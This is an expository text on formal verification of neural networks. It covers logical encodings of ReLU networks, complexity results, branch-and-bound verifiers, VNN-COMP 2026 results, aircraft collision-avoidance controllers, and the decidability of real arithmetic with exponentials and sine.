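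Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, translates such a network neuron by neuron. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₘ, weights a₁ to aₘ, bias b and output y becomes

∃z ( z = b + a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ ∧ ( (z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ y = z) ) ).

The formula for a layer joins its neurons' formulas with "and". The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the formula introduces these intermediate values with "there exists". The full formula is not much longer than a list of the network's weights. An algorithm for linear real arithmetic can therefore answer any question about a ReLU network that the language can express. This does not extend to networks with sigmoid, tanh or softmax functions, which contain exponentials.

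One of Bollig's examples has two inputs and three ReLU neurons:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, if it does. The network therefore computes the larger of its inputs. Suppose the requirement is that the output stays at most 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

∀x₁ ∀x₂ ∀y ( 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 ∧ N(x₁, x₂) = y → y ≤ 1 ).

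A solver searches for a counterexample, meaning inputs within range that give y > 1. Each neuron is either active and passes on its sum, or inactive and outputs 0. Three neurons have eight combinations of these states, but the input ranges rule out most of them.

| Sum before ReLU | Range | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 1 | x₁ − x₂ if positive, otherwise 0 |
| x₂ | 0 to 1 | x₂ |
| −x₂ | −1 to 0 | 0 |

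Only the first neuron can behave in two ways. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the output is 0 + x₂ − 0 = x₂. If x₁ > x₂, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − 0 = x₁. Both values are at most 1, so no counterexample exists and the requirement is true.

Bollig also gives a network of the same shape with less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and −1.03. It outputs 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it appears to approximate the maximum of its two inputs. The same requirement fails for this network because the inputs 1 and 0 produce about 1.148. That is its highest output on the range, so a bound of 1.15 would hold.

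### Robustness, fairness and equivalence

A maximum is easy to define. But Bollig points out that a full specification for a network that sorts animal photographs would have to define which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could write that definition would probably not need the network. People therefore verify narrower properties. In the three below, the class the network assigns to an input is the position of its largest output, which a formula can express with comparisons such as y₂ > y₁.

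**Robustness** means that small changes to an input don't change the class. For an image c that the network puts in class k, and a largest permitted change ε to each pixel, the formula is

The following specification requires the network N to score class k above every other class on any input x whose pixels each differ from those of a reference image c by at most ε: ∀x ∀y ( N(x) = y ∧ −ε ≤ xᵢ − cᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel i → y_k > y_j for every other class j ).

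The phrase "for every pixel" stands for a long but finite list of conditions joined by "and". Bollig's version limits the total change over all pixels rather than the change to each one. A network that consistently classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign satisfies either formula.

**Fairness**, in Bollig's example, means that a decision about a loan does not depend on sensitive features such as gender or ethnicity. With R as the set of realistic applications, the formula is

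The specification requires the network N to assign the same class to any two inputs in R that agree on every non-sensitive feature: ∀x ∀x′ ( x ∈ R ∧ x′ ∈ R ∧ xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every non-sensitive feature i → class of N(x) = class of N(x′) ).

This rules out direct use of the sensitive features, but a network that infers ethnicity from a postcode can still satisfy the formula, because the two applicants being compared have the same postcode.

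**Equivalence** of two networks on R is

∀x ( x ∈ R → class of N₁(x) = class of N₂(x) ).

A company that has proved this can replace a large network with a smaller, faster one for inputs in R.

Formulas for fairness and equivalence both involve two networks, or two copies of one, which doubles the number of neurons to reason about. Tools also had no common way to read such formulas until 2026, when the field's standard file format gained support for several networks in one specification (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

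### Why the problem is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Given the correct list of active and inactive neurons, every ReLU becomes a linear equation, and linear programming finds a counterexample in polynomial time. Finding the list is hard. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible lists, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Bollig proves that no general shortcut exists, unless every problem in NP has one, by turning logic puzzles into networks. Take a condition such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", and let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression

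1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

is 0 if all three variables are 0 and 1 otherwise. For "not X₁", the expression uses 1 − x₁ in place of x₁. A network can add up one such expression for each of k conditions, and its output is k exactly when all the conditions are true. Real inputs could cheat by taking values like 0.4, so the network needs a further output for each variable, ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Asking whether the first output can be k while the others are 0 is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. That problem, called 3SAT, is a standard NP-complete problem.

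A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists may have to be very long. Unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most specialists believe they are not, some true requirements have no short certificate of any kind.

### Bounding, relaxing and splitting

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) call a verification algorithm sound if its answers are always correct and complete if it always finishes. They prove that checking any requirement in quantifier-free linear arithmetic reduces to checking whether a single output of a suitable network can reach zero. Verification can therefore focus on computing good bounds for one number.

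For example, in the small maximum network, the crudest bound comes from bounding each neuron separately. The first two neurons output at most 1 each and the third subtracts at least 0, so y is at most 2. This bound is too high because the calculation uses x₂ = 0 for the first neuron and x₂ = 1 for the second.

Linear limits keep track of the connection. If a neuron's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is never above the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u:

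ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

It is also never below 0 or below z. Replacing the ReLU with these limits is called a relaxation, because it permits every value the neuron can really produce and some that it can't. For the first neuron, l = −1 and u = 1, so its output is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2,

which is at most 1.5. If the requirement had been y ≤ 1.6, the proof would now be complete without considering any cases. For y ≤ 1 the relaxation is still too loose. It suggests a violation at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the network really outputs 1.

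The verifier then splits the problem at the undecided neuron into one part with x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and one with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Inside each part the ReLU is exactly linear, and the bound drops to 1. In a larger network, each split also narrows the ranges of later neurons, so the verifier often doesn't need to split them. In the worst case this method, called branch and bound, checks every combination of linear pieces, but it abandons a branch as soon as the bounds rule out a violation there. For networks with only a few inputs, the verifier can also split the input ranges into smaller ones.

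α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, runs these steps on a graphics processor. A lower bound for a ReLU may have any slope between 0 and 1, and the tool adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. It also includes the conditions from earlier splits in the same calculation. Other tools propagate geometric shapes that enclose all possible values, or use search methods from SMT solvers. Many of them first try to find a counterexample with ordinary optimisation, which is quick when it works.

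### Aircraft networks and the verification competitions

The field's best-known test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each advisory. Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties of these networks in 2017 along with Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks. Verification took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished.

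The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 instances. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. PyRAT proved each of the first 46 in under three seconds.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. The previous year's had 8 teams and 25 sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances, of which α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 and Vibecheck 3,108. A selection shows that the number of parameters (weights and biases) is a poor guide to difficulty.

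| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Time limit for each | Most solved by α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | about 27 s | 80 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s | 1,080 |
| Aircraft turn advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s | 186 |
| Small images, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 160 |
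| Small images, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s | 178 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | about 20 min | 18 |

PyRAT, which ranked third overall, solved only 8 of the drone controller's 80 instances, although that controller has the smallest network in the table. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which is more than 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. Those properties cover changes to a single photograph, sometimes to a single pixel, so most neurons probably keep the same state throughout. The two sets of small images exclude instances that simple bounds could prove, so the tools would solve a larger share on ordinary images.

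These figures count answers that nobody refuted, which is weaker than counting proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly reports "proved" loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. For example, SobolBox samples the network's outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, but SobolBox received full credit for 115 of them on ACAS Xu.

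Results on a set of small vision transformers raise a similar doubt. The tool ACT came tenth overall and solved only 49 of the 200 instances with 100 image classes, but it reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT's results may be correct, since the benchmark's makers had removed instances where a standard attack could find a counterexample. They warn that the set may not expose unsound tools.

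The organisers have added problems with known answers to catch such errors. One set has 100 networks built from random 3SAT puzzles, much as in Bollig's proof. Four tools solved all of them, while a deliberately simple baseline gave 14 wrong answers. Another set contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss, and even α,β-CROWN received a penalty for one answer on it. Across the main track, NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, had 94 penalties. Vibecheck had none, although its developers had the AI model Claude write its code over two months. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to supply a checkable proof with every "proved" result.

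### A network inside a control loop

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single advisory in a given range of situations, so none of them guarantees that two aircraft will stay apart. Whether they collide depends on how they move and on all the advisories that follow. One way to include the motion is to simulate ranges of states forward, alternating between the network and a model of the aircraft's motion. Approximation errors build up with each step, and the guarantee covers only a limited time, typically a matter of seconds.

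Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid the time limit by dividing the work. A proof in dL, of the kind that the stoplight car needed, deals with the physics once. It yields an invariant and a safe-action condition, which states for each state which actions the proof covers. The remaining question contains no differential equations and no loop:

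∀ state ∀ action ( invariant(state) ∧ N(state) = action → safe(state, action) ).

If a sound verifier finds no counterexample, the network picks only actions that the proof covers, so the invariant holds in every cycle. The theorem then guarantees that the system with the network as its controller is safe for an unlimited time.

For the stoplight car at 20 m/s, the condition permitted acceleration only when the gap was at least 42.8 metres. A network that outputs an acceleration of 2 at a gap of 41 metres fails the check, even if it has never passed a light in testing. The stoplight model allows only two actions, and a trained network would almost never output exactly −5, the value for braking. In their cruise-control example, Teuber and colleagues therefore let the controller choose any acceleration between full braking and full power that meets a further condition on distance and speed.

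That condition, like the stopping distance, contains squares and products, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Encoding the whole problem as polynomial arithmetic would be impractical because every neuron would add variables. Teuber and colleagues instead enclose each polynomial condition between piecewise-linear ones and pass the resulting linear problems to nnenum, an existing verifier for ReLU networks. Some of the counterexamples nnenum returns are artifacts of the approximation. But each counterexample lies in a region where no neuron changes state, so the network is a single linear function of its inputs there. Substituting that function into the exact condition removes all the neurons and leaves the solver Z3 with only a few input variables. The method is complete, and its worst-case running time is only singly exponential in the number of neurons.

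They tested it on networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, developed for ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advisory determines which one is used. An earlier dL proof by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues supplied the condition for a safe action. The check covered every situation in which the other aircraft is in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below, and 6 to 40 seconds away.

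| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | Time to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 min | none | – |
| The six advisories to climb or descend at a stated rate | unsafe | 3.7–5.5 h | 5,259–49,428 | 2–83 min |

In one unsafe case, the pilot has already received an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent at that rate, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The list includes every unsafe region for level flight, so engineers could use it to retrain the network or to switch to a simpler controller whenever an aircraft enters one of those regions.

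A failed check of this kind means that the network chose an action the proof does not cover. That action may still be safe, because a cautious safe-action condition excludes some harmless actions too. The two "safe" results do not cover the "clear of conflict" advisory, which earlier work also left out. A partial search with the other aircraft climbing or descending found counterexamples for both of these networks as well.

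Each cruise-control network took between 47 and 300 seconds to verify. In a third experiment, a network steered an airship in random wind. It performed very well in tests, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its range, because rare gusts that the tests had hardly sampled could make it fail. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) later proved, in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, that a highway car with a neural controller avoids neighbouring cars on trips of any length, even when its reaction time and braking force vary.

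### What keeps the method small

The aircraft networks had 270 neurons, the most that Teuber and colleagues had verified. They cite other work that verified properties over a network's whole input range for up to 100 neurons, and earlier work that gave guarantees for unlimited time for about 30 neurons in similar settings. Robustness checks sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of neurons, but each check covers only a tiny region around one input. The main obstacle is the number of neurons that can be either active or inactive within the region, since each may force the verifier to split the problem into cases. One competition benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more of these neurons, and they become harder to verify.

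Developers can train a network so that fewer neurons are undecided, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained in this way. On a standard set of small images with ten classes, one of them is right 84% of the time, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66% of its answers right and robust to changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255. For changes of 8 levels, a network of the same design is right 57% of the time and provably robust 35% of the time. Even on these six networks, with 1,000 seconds per image, the tool timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 attempts. On one of the networks, it timed out for one image in seven.

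Faster tools will ease these limits, as they did for ACAS Xu, but they won't help with requirements that nobody can write as conditions on the network's inputs. A formula can refer directly to the inputs of a braking controller that receives a distance and a speed, but if the controller receives camera images, no practical formula over pixels can express "a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead".

One workaround is to put a second network in front of the first. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, researchers trained an image generator that takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for variations in the surroundings, and produces the matching camera view. The generator and the controller together form one network with four inputs, so the requirement can refer to position and heading. The leading tools in 2026 solved all 60 instances of this problem. Their proofs apply only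 to images the generator can produce, and a real camera will also record others.

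## Exponentials, sines and smooth activation functions

In the oven model by Li and colleagues, an oven that starts at 180 degrees with its heater on has the temperature

T(t) = 262 − 82e^(−0.0025t)

after t units of time. The requirement "the oven stays below 200 degrees for the first 100 units" is true, because the temperature rises steadily and T(100) is about 198.14. But the requirement is not a sentence of real arithmetic, because it contains an exponential. The exponential is a transcendental function, meaning that it satisfies no polynomial equation, so an extra variable cannot replace it in the way that one can replace a square root. It also appears in the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and in tanh, two common activation functions in neural networks.

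Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide every formula with exponentials. For formulas with sines, no such algorithm exists. Both kinds become decidable if every variable has a finite range and the user accepts a small tolerance, and most practical tools work this way.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

After proving that real arithmetic is decidable, Tarski asked whether it remains decidable when the exponential function is added to the language. His question has been open since the 1950s.

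Real arithmetic keeps some of its good behaviour when the exponential function is added. *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) recounts the history. Quantifier elimination fails, meaning that some formulas with exponentials have no quantifier-free equivalent. But Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula has an equivalent whose only quantifiers are "there exists", all at the front. Together with an earlier theorem by Askold Khovanskii, this implies that a formula with one free variable defines a finite union of points and intervals. No such formula can define the set of whole numbers, so the usual proof of undecidability does not apply.

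The main obstacle is recognising zero. Suppose an algorithm has to determine the sign of (ln 2)(ln 3) − 0.7615. To seven decimal places the value is 0, and only the eighth shows that it is positive. Computing more digits eventually reveals the sign of any nonzero number, but if the number is exactly zero, the computation never ends.

Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti's *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* explains that a known gap around zero would solve this problem. Suppose an expression is either exactly zero or more than 0.001 away from it. Computing it to within 0.0005 is then enough to determine its sign. If the result is at most 0.0005 in size, the true value is zero. Otherwise, the true value has the same sign as the result. For the numbers that matter in Tarski's problem, such a gap always exists, but nobody has found a method that is guaranteed to compute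 it.

### Schanuel's conjecture

Stephen Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s, would supply what is missing. According to the conjecture, if k numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then those numbers and their exponentials include k numbers that are algebraically independent. Linear independence over the rationals means that a sum of rational multiples of the numbers is zero only if every coefficient is zero. Algebraic independence means that the only polynomial with rational coefficients that is zero at the numbers is the zero polynomial.

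Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues illustrate this in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture* with ln 2, ln 3 and ln 5. These are linearly independent over the rationals because whole numbers have unique prime factorisations. Their exponentials are 2, 3 and 5. If the conjecture is true, three of these six numbers are algebraically independent. Those three must be the logarithms, because 2, 3 and 5 each solve a simple equation such as x − 2 = 0. An expression like (ln 2)(ln 3) − 0.7615 can then never be zero, so computing enough digits will settle its sign. The conjecture would also imply that e and π are algebraically independent, which nobody has proved.

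In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Wilkie used Schanuel's conjecture to answer Tarski's question. Their algorithm runs several searches in parallel. One derives consequences from a fixed list of axioms. Another looks for solutions to equations built from polynomials and exponentials, locating each candidate numerically and then trying to prove that it is an exact solution. Every success confirms a "there exists" sentence, which the first search can then use as another axiom. If the conjecture is true, the second search eventually confirms every true sentence of this kind, and the first then derives either the sentence being decided or its negation.

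Karimov and colleagues stress that the algorithm needs the conjecture only to guarantee that it stops. If the conjecture were false, the algorithm might run forever on some sentences, but any answer it gave would still be correct. Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that decidability is equivalent to a weaker statement, that an algorithm can compute the gap around zero. Someone could therefore settle Tarski's problem by proving decidability without proving Schanuel's conjecture, though a proof of undecidability would refute the conjecture.

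Berarducci and Gallinaro added a short list of axioms in 2026. The first group contains the ordinary rules for adding, multiplying and ordering numbers. The second requires a least upper bound for every non-empty set that a formula can describe and that has an upper bound. These two groups alone are complete for real arithmetic. The third requires the exponential to equal 1 at 0 and be its own derivative. If Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers, the whole list is complete. Since a machine can recognise the axioms, Rabin's argument then gives a new proof of Macintyre and Wilkie's result. The resulting procedure searches through all possible proofs, so it is not a practical basis for a solver.

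The conjecture was still unproved in November 2026, when D'Aquino and Eterović assumed it to derive a result about common zeros of exponential polynomials (*Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, 2026). Karimov and colleagues report that leading number theorists in the 1970s thought it very likely correct and extremely hard to prove, and that little has changed since.

### Exponential formulas that algorithms can already decide

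Some useful formulas need no conjecture. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti describe a procedure, available in the tool Redlog, for sentences of the form "there are x and y with y = e^x that satisfy φ", where φ is any formula of real arithmetic. The oven requirement fits this form. With s = −0.0025t, a violation within 100 units of time is

∃s ∃y ( y = e^s ∧ −0.25 ≤ s ∧ s ≤ 0 ∧ 262 − 82y ≥ 200 ).

The procedure can show that this sentence is false, which proves the requirement.

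Algorithms can also handle the powers of one fixed number. The hot liquid that loses a tenth of its excess temperature every second, starting at 100 degrees in a room at 20, is at 20 + 80 · 0.9ⁿ degrees after n seconds. Is any of these readings between 60 and 62 degrees? Written with a condition "p is a power of 0.9", the question becomes

∃p ( p is a power of 0.9 ∧ p ≤ 1 ∧ 60 ≤ 20 + 80p ∧ 20 + 80p ≤ 62 ).

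The answer is no, because the reading drops from about 62.5 to 58.3 between the sixth and seventh seconds. This formula covers every n, unlike an unrolled one. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti prove that existential sentences of this type are decidable for the powers of any fixed algebraic number, and for the powers of e or π. Real arithmetic with the powers of 2 is decidable, but adding the powers of 3 makes it undecidable.

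### Networks with sigmoid and tanh

Verification is decidable for ReLU networks. Isac and colleagues proved that verification of networks with smooth activation functions is decidable if and only if the real numbers with the exponential are decidable, a question known as Tarski's problem. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the rarer NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

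Verification questions about networks with sigmoid, tanh or NLReLU activations can be translated into statements about the real numbers with the exponential function. For example, y = σ(x) is equivalent to (e^x + 1)y = e^x, and similar equations define tanh and NLReLU. An algorithm that decides such statements could therefore verify any of these networks.

For the other direction, suppose a perfect network verifier exists. To use it on Tarski's problem, one has to express products of variables with a network that only adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed weights. Logarithms make this possible. Let σ⁻¹(x) be the number whose sigmoid is x, and define tanh⁻¹(x) in the same way. For x between 0 and 1,

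- σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x)
- 2 tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
- NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x)

Subtracting the second line from the first and adding the third gives ln x. At x = 0.5, for example, the three values are 0, 1.0986 and 0.4055, and 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln 0.5. For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) already equals ln x.

Multiplication follows, because for positive numbers ln a + ln b = ln c exactly when ab = c. Zero and negative numbers need a few extra cases. The last step is to define the function e^(1/(1 + x²)) using logarithms and products. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that an algorithm for real arithmetic with this function would also settle Tarski's problem. They had also shown how to turn every formula with this function into a purely existential one. Isac and colleagues needed the existential form because a verification question is whether some input violates the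 requirement.

This direction of the proof depends on NLReLU to cancel ln(1 + x) and to reach numbers above 1. Isac and colleagues said their next goal was a version without NLReLU, since few networks use it. The equivalence as stated in Bollig's April 2026 lecture notes still includes NLReLU.

A short calculation suggests that the sigmoid may be enough. Tanh adds nothing new, because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. For x between 0 and 1, let

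M(x) = σ⁻¹(x) − σ⁻¹((1 + x)/2),

which equals ln(x/(1 + x)). The equation M(x) + M(1 − x) = M(z) then holds exactly when z = x(1 − x)/2, so x² = x − 2z. At x = 0.5, z is 0.125 and x² is 0.25. Squares give products, because 2ab = (a + b)² − a² − b². Sigmoids and sums can therefore express multiplication on a limited range. A full proof would also have to cover larger numbers, for instance by writing them as fractions of small ones.

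*Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) shows that training sigmoid networks is equivalent to deciding existential sentences over the reals with the exponential function. The sigmoid alone is enough for this result because the weights are unknowns in training, so the problem already contains products of variables.

Despite these results, simple bounds can prove many requirements of particular sigmoid networks, because those requirements have enough slack. But no known method has been proved to always finish with the right answer. Any such method would be slow in some cases. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists network verification with many common non-linear activations as at least as hard as deciding existential sentences of real arithmetic.

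### Why sine is worse

The sine function is zero at 0, π, 2π and every other whole multiple of π. The only zero between 3 and 4 is π itself, so this formula is true exactly when x is an integer:

∃p ( 3 < p ∧ p < 4 ∧ sin p = 0 ∧ sin(px) = 0 ).

Adding the condition x ≥ 0 leaves only the whole numbers. By Arthan's translation, an algorithm that decides real arithmetic with sine would also decide whole-number arithmetic, which no algorithm can do.

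Restricting the quantifiers does not help. The question whether x² + y² = 3 has an integer solution becomes

∃p ∃x ∃y ( 3 < p ∧ p < 4 ∧ sin p = 0 ∧ sin(px) = 0 ∧ sin(py) = 0 ∧ x² + y² = 3 ).

Every equation in Hilbert's tenth problem translates into a purely existential formula with sine, so even the existential formulas that engineers give to solvers become undecidable when sine is allowed. Hankala and colleagues found that training is also undecidable for networks with sinusoidal activations.

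Undecidability comes from combining integers with multiplication. Bollig notes that linear real arithmetic stays decidable even when formulas can include the condition "x is an integer". A method due to Julius Richard Büchi treats real numbers as infinite strings of digits and checks them with a finite automaton. In the formula for integers above, the problem is the product px inside the sine.

Limiting the argument of the sine removes this route to undecidability. Between −10 and 10, sine has seven zeros, so it can mark only finitely many points. A heading between −π and π is therefore less of a problem than the total angle of a shaft that may turn forever. The limit has to apply to the argument, not just to the variable. For x between 0 and 1, sin(1/x) has infinitely many zeros because 1/x has no upper limit.

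When its argument is restricted to a bounded interval, sine is roughly as difficult to handle as the exponential. The undecidability proof for unrestricted sine no longer applies, but an exact algorithm must still determine whether an expression is zero, and the proofs that known methods terminate assume Schanuel's conjecture.

### Deciding with a tolerance

The remedy is to change the question slightly. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, defined what a solver should guarantee if it computes with approximate numbers. The user supplies an existential formula, a finite range for every variable, and a tolerance δ above 0. The solver first rewrites every constraint as an equation f = 0. An inequality g ≥ 0 becomes g − v = 0, where v is a new variable that cannot be negative. The δ-weakening of the formula replaces each equation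 f = 0 with |f| ≤ δ. The solver then returns one of two answers:

- **Unsatisfiable:** the original formula has no solution.
- **δ-satisfiable:** the weakened formula has a solution.

Sometimes both answers are true, and the solver may then return either. An algorithm that always returns a correct answer of this kind is called a delta-decision procedure.

If the formula describes a violation of a safety requirement, an answer of "unsatisfiable" proves, with no tolerance, that no violation exists. An answer of "δ-satisfiable" means only that the system violates the requirement or comes close to doing so.

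The proof that such procedures exist is simple. For example, with δ = 0.08 and a single constraint f = 0, the algorithm places a grid over the permitted ranges, fine enough that f changes by less than 0.02 between any point and some nearby grid point. It then computes f at every grid point to within 0.01.

If some computed value is below 0.04 in absolute value, the true value there is below 0.05 in absolute value, so the weakened formula has a solution. Otherwise, the true value at every grid point is at least 0.03 in absolute value, so f is at least 0.01 away from zero everywhere and the original formula has no solution. The algorithm never has to determine whether a value is exactly zero.

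The variables need bounds because without them the grid would be infinite, and no single spacing would be fine enough for a function like e^x, which gets steeper without limit. The method works for any function that a computer can approximate to any accuracy over the permitted ranges, including the solutions of most differential equations that engineers use.

| Functions in an existential formula | Exact question | With a tolerance and bounded variables |
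|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | decidable | NP-complete |
| Exponential | open | NP-complete |
| Sine | undecidable | NP-complete |
| Solutions of differential equations | undecidable | up to PSPACE-complete |

The complexity results by Gao and colleagues assume a common limit on all variable ranges and a limit on how deeply functions are nested. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved a related result for neural networks. Their problem requires a "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and a "no" if none comes within 2δ, and allows either answer in between. It is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and most other common activations, even if no layer has more than six neurons. With a tolerance, verifying smooth networks is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks.

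### A false alarm

Suppose the oven must stay below 198.14 degrees for the first 100 units of time. Its highest temperature in that period is about 198.1383, so the requirement is true. A violation is

∃t ∈ [0, 100] ( 262 − 82e^(−0.0025t) ≥ 198.14 ).

With δ = 0.01, the weakened formula has a solution at t = 100, where the temperature is only 0.0017 below the limit. The solver may therefore return "δ-satisfiable", even though no violation exists. Substituting t = 100 into the original formula shows that this point is not a violation, but does not rule out violations at other times. Running the solver again with δ = 0.001 does rule them out. The temperature is always more than 0.001 below the limit, so the weakened formula is now false and the solver must return "unsatisfiable".

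A smaller tolerance does not always help. The tank's pressure peaks at exactly 7 bar, so if the requirement is "at most 7 bar", the weakened formula for a violation has a solution for every positive δ. The procedure may therefore return "δ-satisfiable" however small δ is, even though the requirement is true.

Gao and colleagues argue that such answers are useful, because a system is hardly safe in practice if a tiny disturbance would make it unsafe. Their argument is reasonable if δ is smaller than the errors in the model and the sensors. The user has to check this for each constraint, because δ has no unit. A tolerance of 0.001 means a millimetre in a constraint written in metres and a metre in one written in kilometres.

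### Narrowing intervals

Practical solvers work with boxes, which contain a range for each variable, because checking every point of a fine grid would take too long. Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0 with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y were above 2, y² would be above 4, which is too large for any permitted x. The solver can therefore cut the range of y to between 0 and 2 in one step. When it can cut no further, it splits a box in two and continues with each half. The answer is "unsatisfiable" if every box becomes empty and "δ-satisfiable" if a very small box survives.

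Gao and colleagues proved that this method is a delta-decision procedure exactly when its cutting step meets three conditions. It must never enlarge a box, or the search may not end. It must never discard a solution, or the solver may report "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has one. For a safety proof, this is the dangerous error, because it can hide a real violation. Finally, the step must not keep a box where the computed range of f excludes zero. Without this condition, a solver could cut the range of x in x² + 1 = 0 from [−1, 1] to the single point 1 and report success, although x² + 1 equals 2 there.

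### Polynomials with a proven error bound

Another approach replaces the exponential with a polynomial and a guaranteed error bound, so the formula uses only real arithmetic. For s between −0.25 and 0, the polynomial 1 + s + s²/2 differs from e^s by at most |s|³/6, which is less than 0.0027. The polynomial is smallest at s = −0.25, where it equals 0.78125, so e^s is at least 0.77855 on the whole range. The oven's temperature is then at most 262 − 82 · 0.77855, or about 198.16 degrees. This proves the limit of 200 but not 198.14. Adding the terms s³/6 and s⁴/24 reduces the error to less than 0.00001 and the temperature bound to about 198.139, which proves the stricter limit.

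Platzer and Qian turned this idea into a general method for formulas whose variables have finite ranges. They replace f(x) with a new variable w that may take any value within δ of the polynomial, which gives two formulas of real arithmetic. The stronger one requires the original condition to hold for every such w, and the weaker one for at least one. The original formula is true if the stronger one is true, and false if the weaker one is false. Otherwise, the user can try a better polynomial.

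The method also works for formulas with free variables, so it can produce conditions as well as yes-or-no answers. Suppose the oven starts at an unknown temperature T₀. With the lower bound of 0.77855, the stronger formula shows that the oven stays below 200 degrees for 100 time units if T₀ is at most 182.36. The exact threshold is about 182.39, so the approximation lowers it by about 0.03 degrees.

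Many solvers have built-in error bounds for each function, which users have to trust. Platzer and Qian's method instead proves the bounds in the logic dL, using the differential equation that defines each function, such as y′ = y for the exponential. One fixed list of axioms covers the exponential, sine, cosine and every other function that polynomial differential equations can define.

The method always succeeds eventually if a requirement is true and uses only strict comparisons and no negations. dL can then prove it without any tolerance. "The temperature stays below 200" has this form, while "the pressure is at most 7" does not. A strict limit set slightly above the expected maximum is therefore much easier to prove than a limit that the system exactly reaches.

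### Sigmoid networks as differential equations

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) also uses differential equations, but to verify a sigmoid network together with the machine it controls. The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), so the sigmoid solves a simple differential equation. If a variable g starts at 0.5 and changes at the rate xg(1 − g), with x fixed, it equals σ(x) after one unit of time. Each layer of the network becomes one phase of a hybrid system, so tools for hybrid systems can analyse the network and the machine together.

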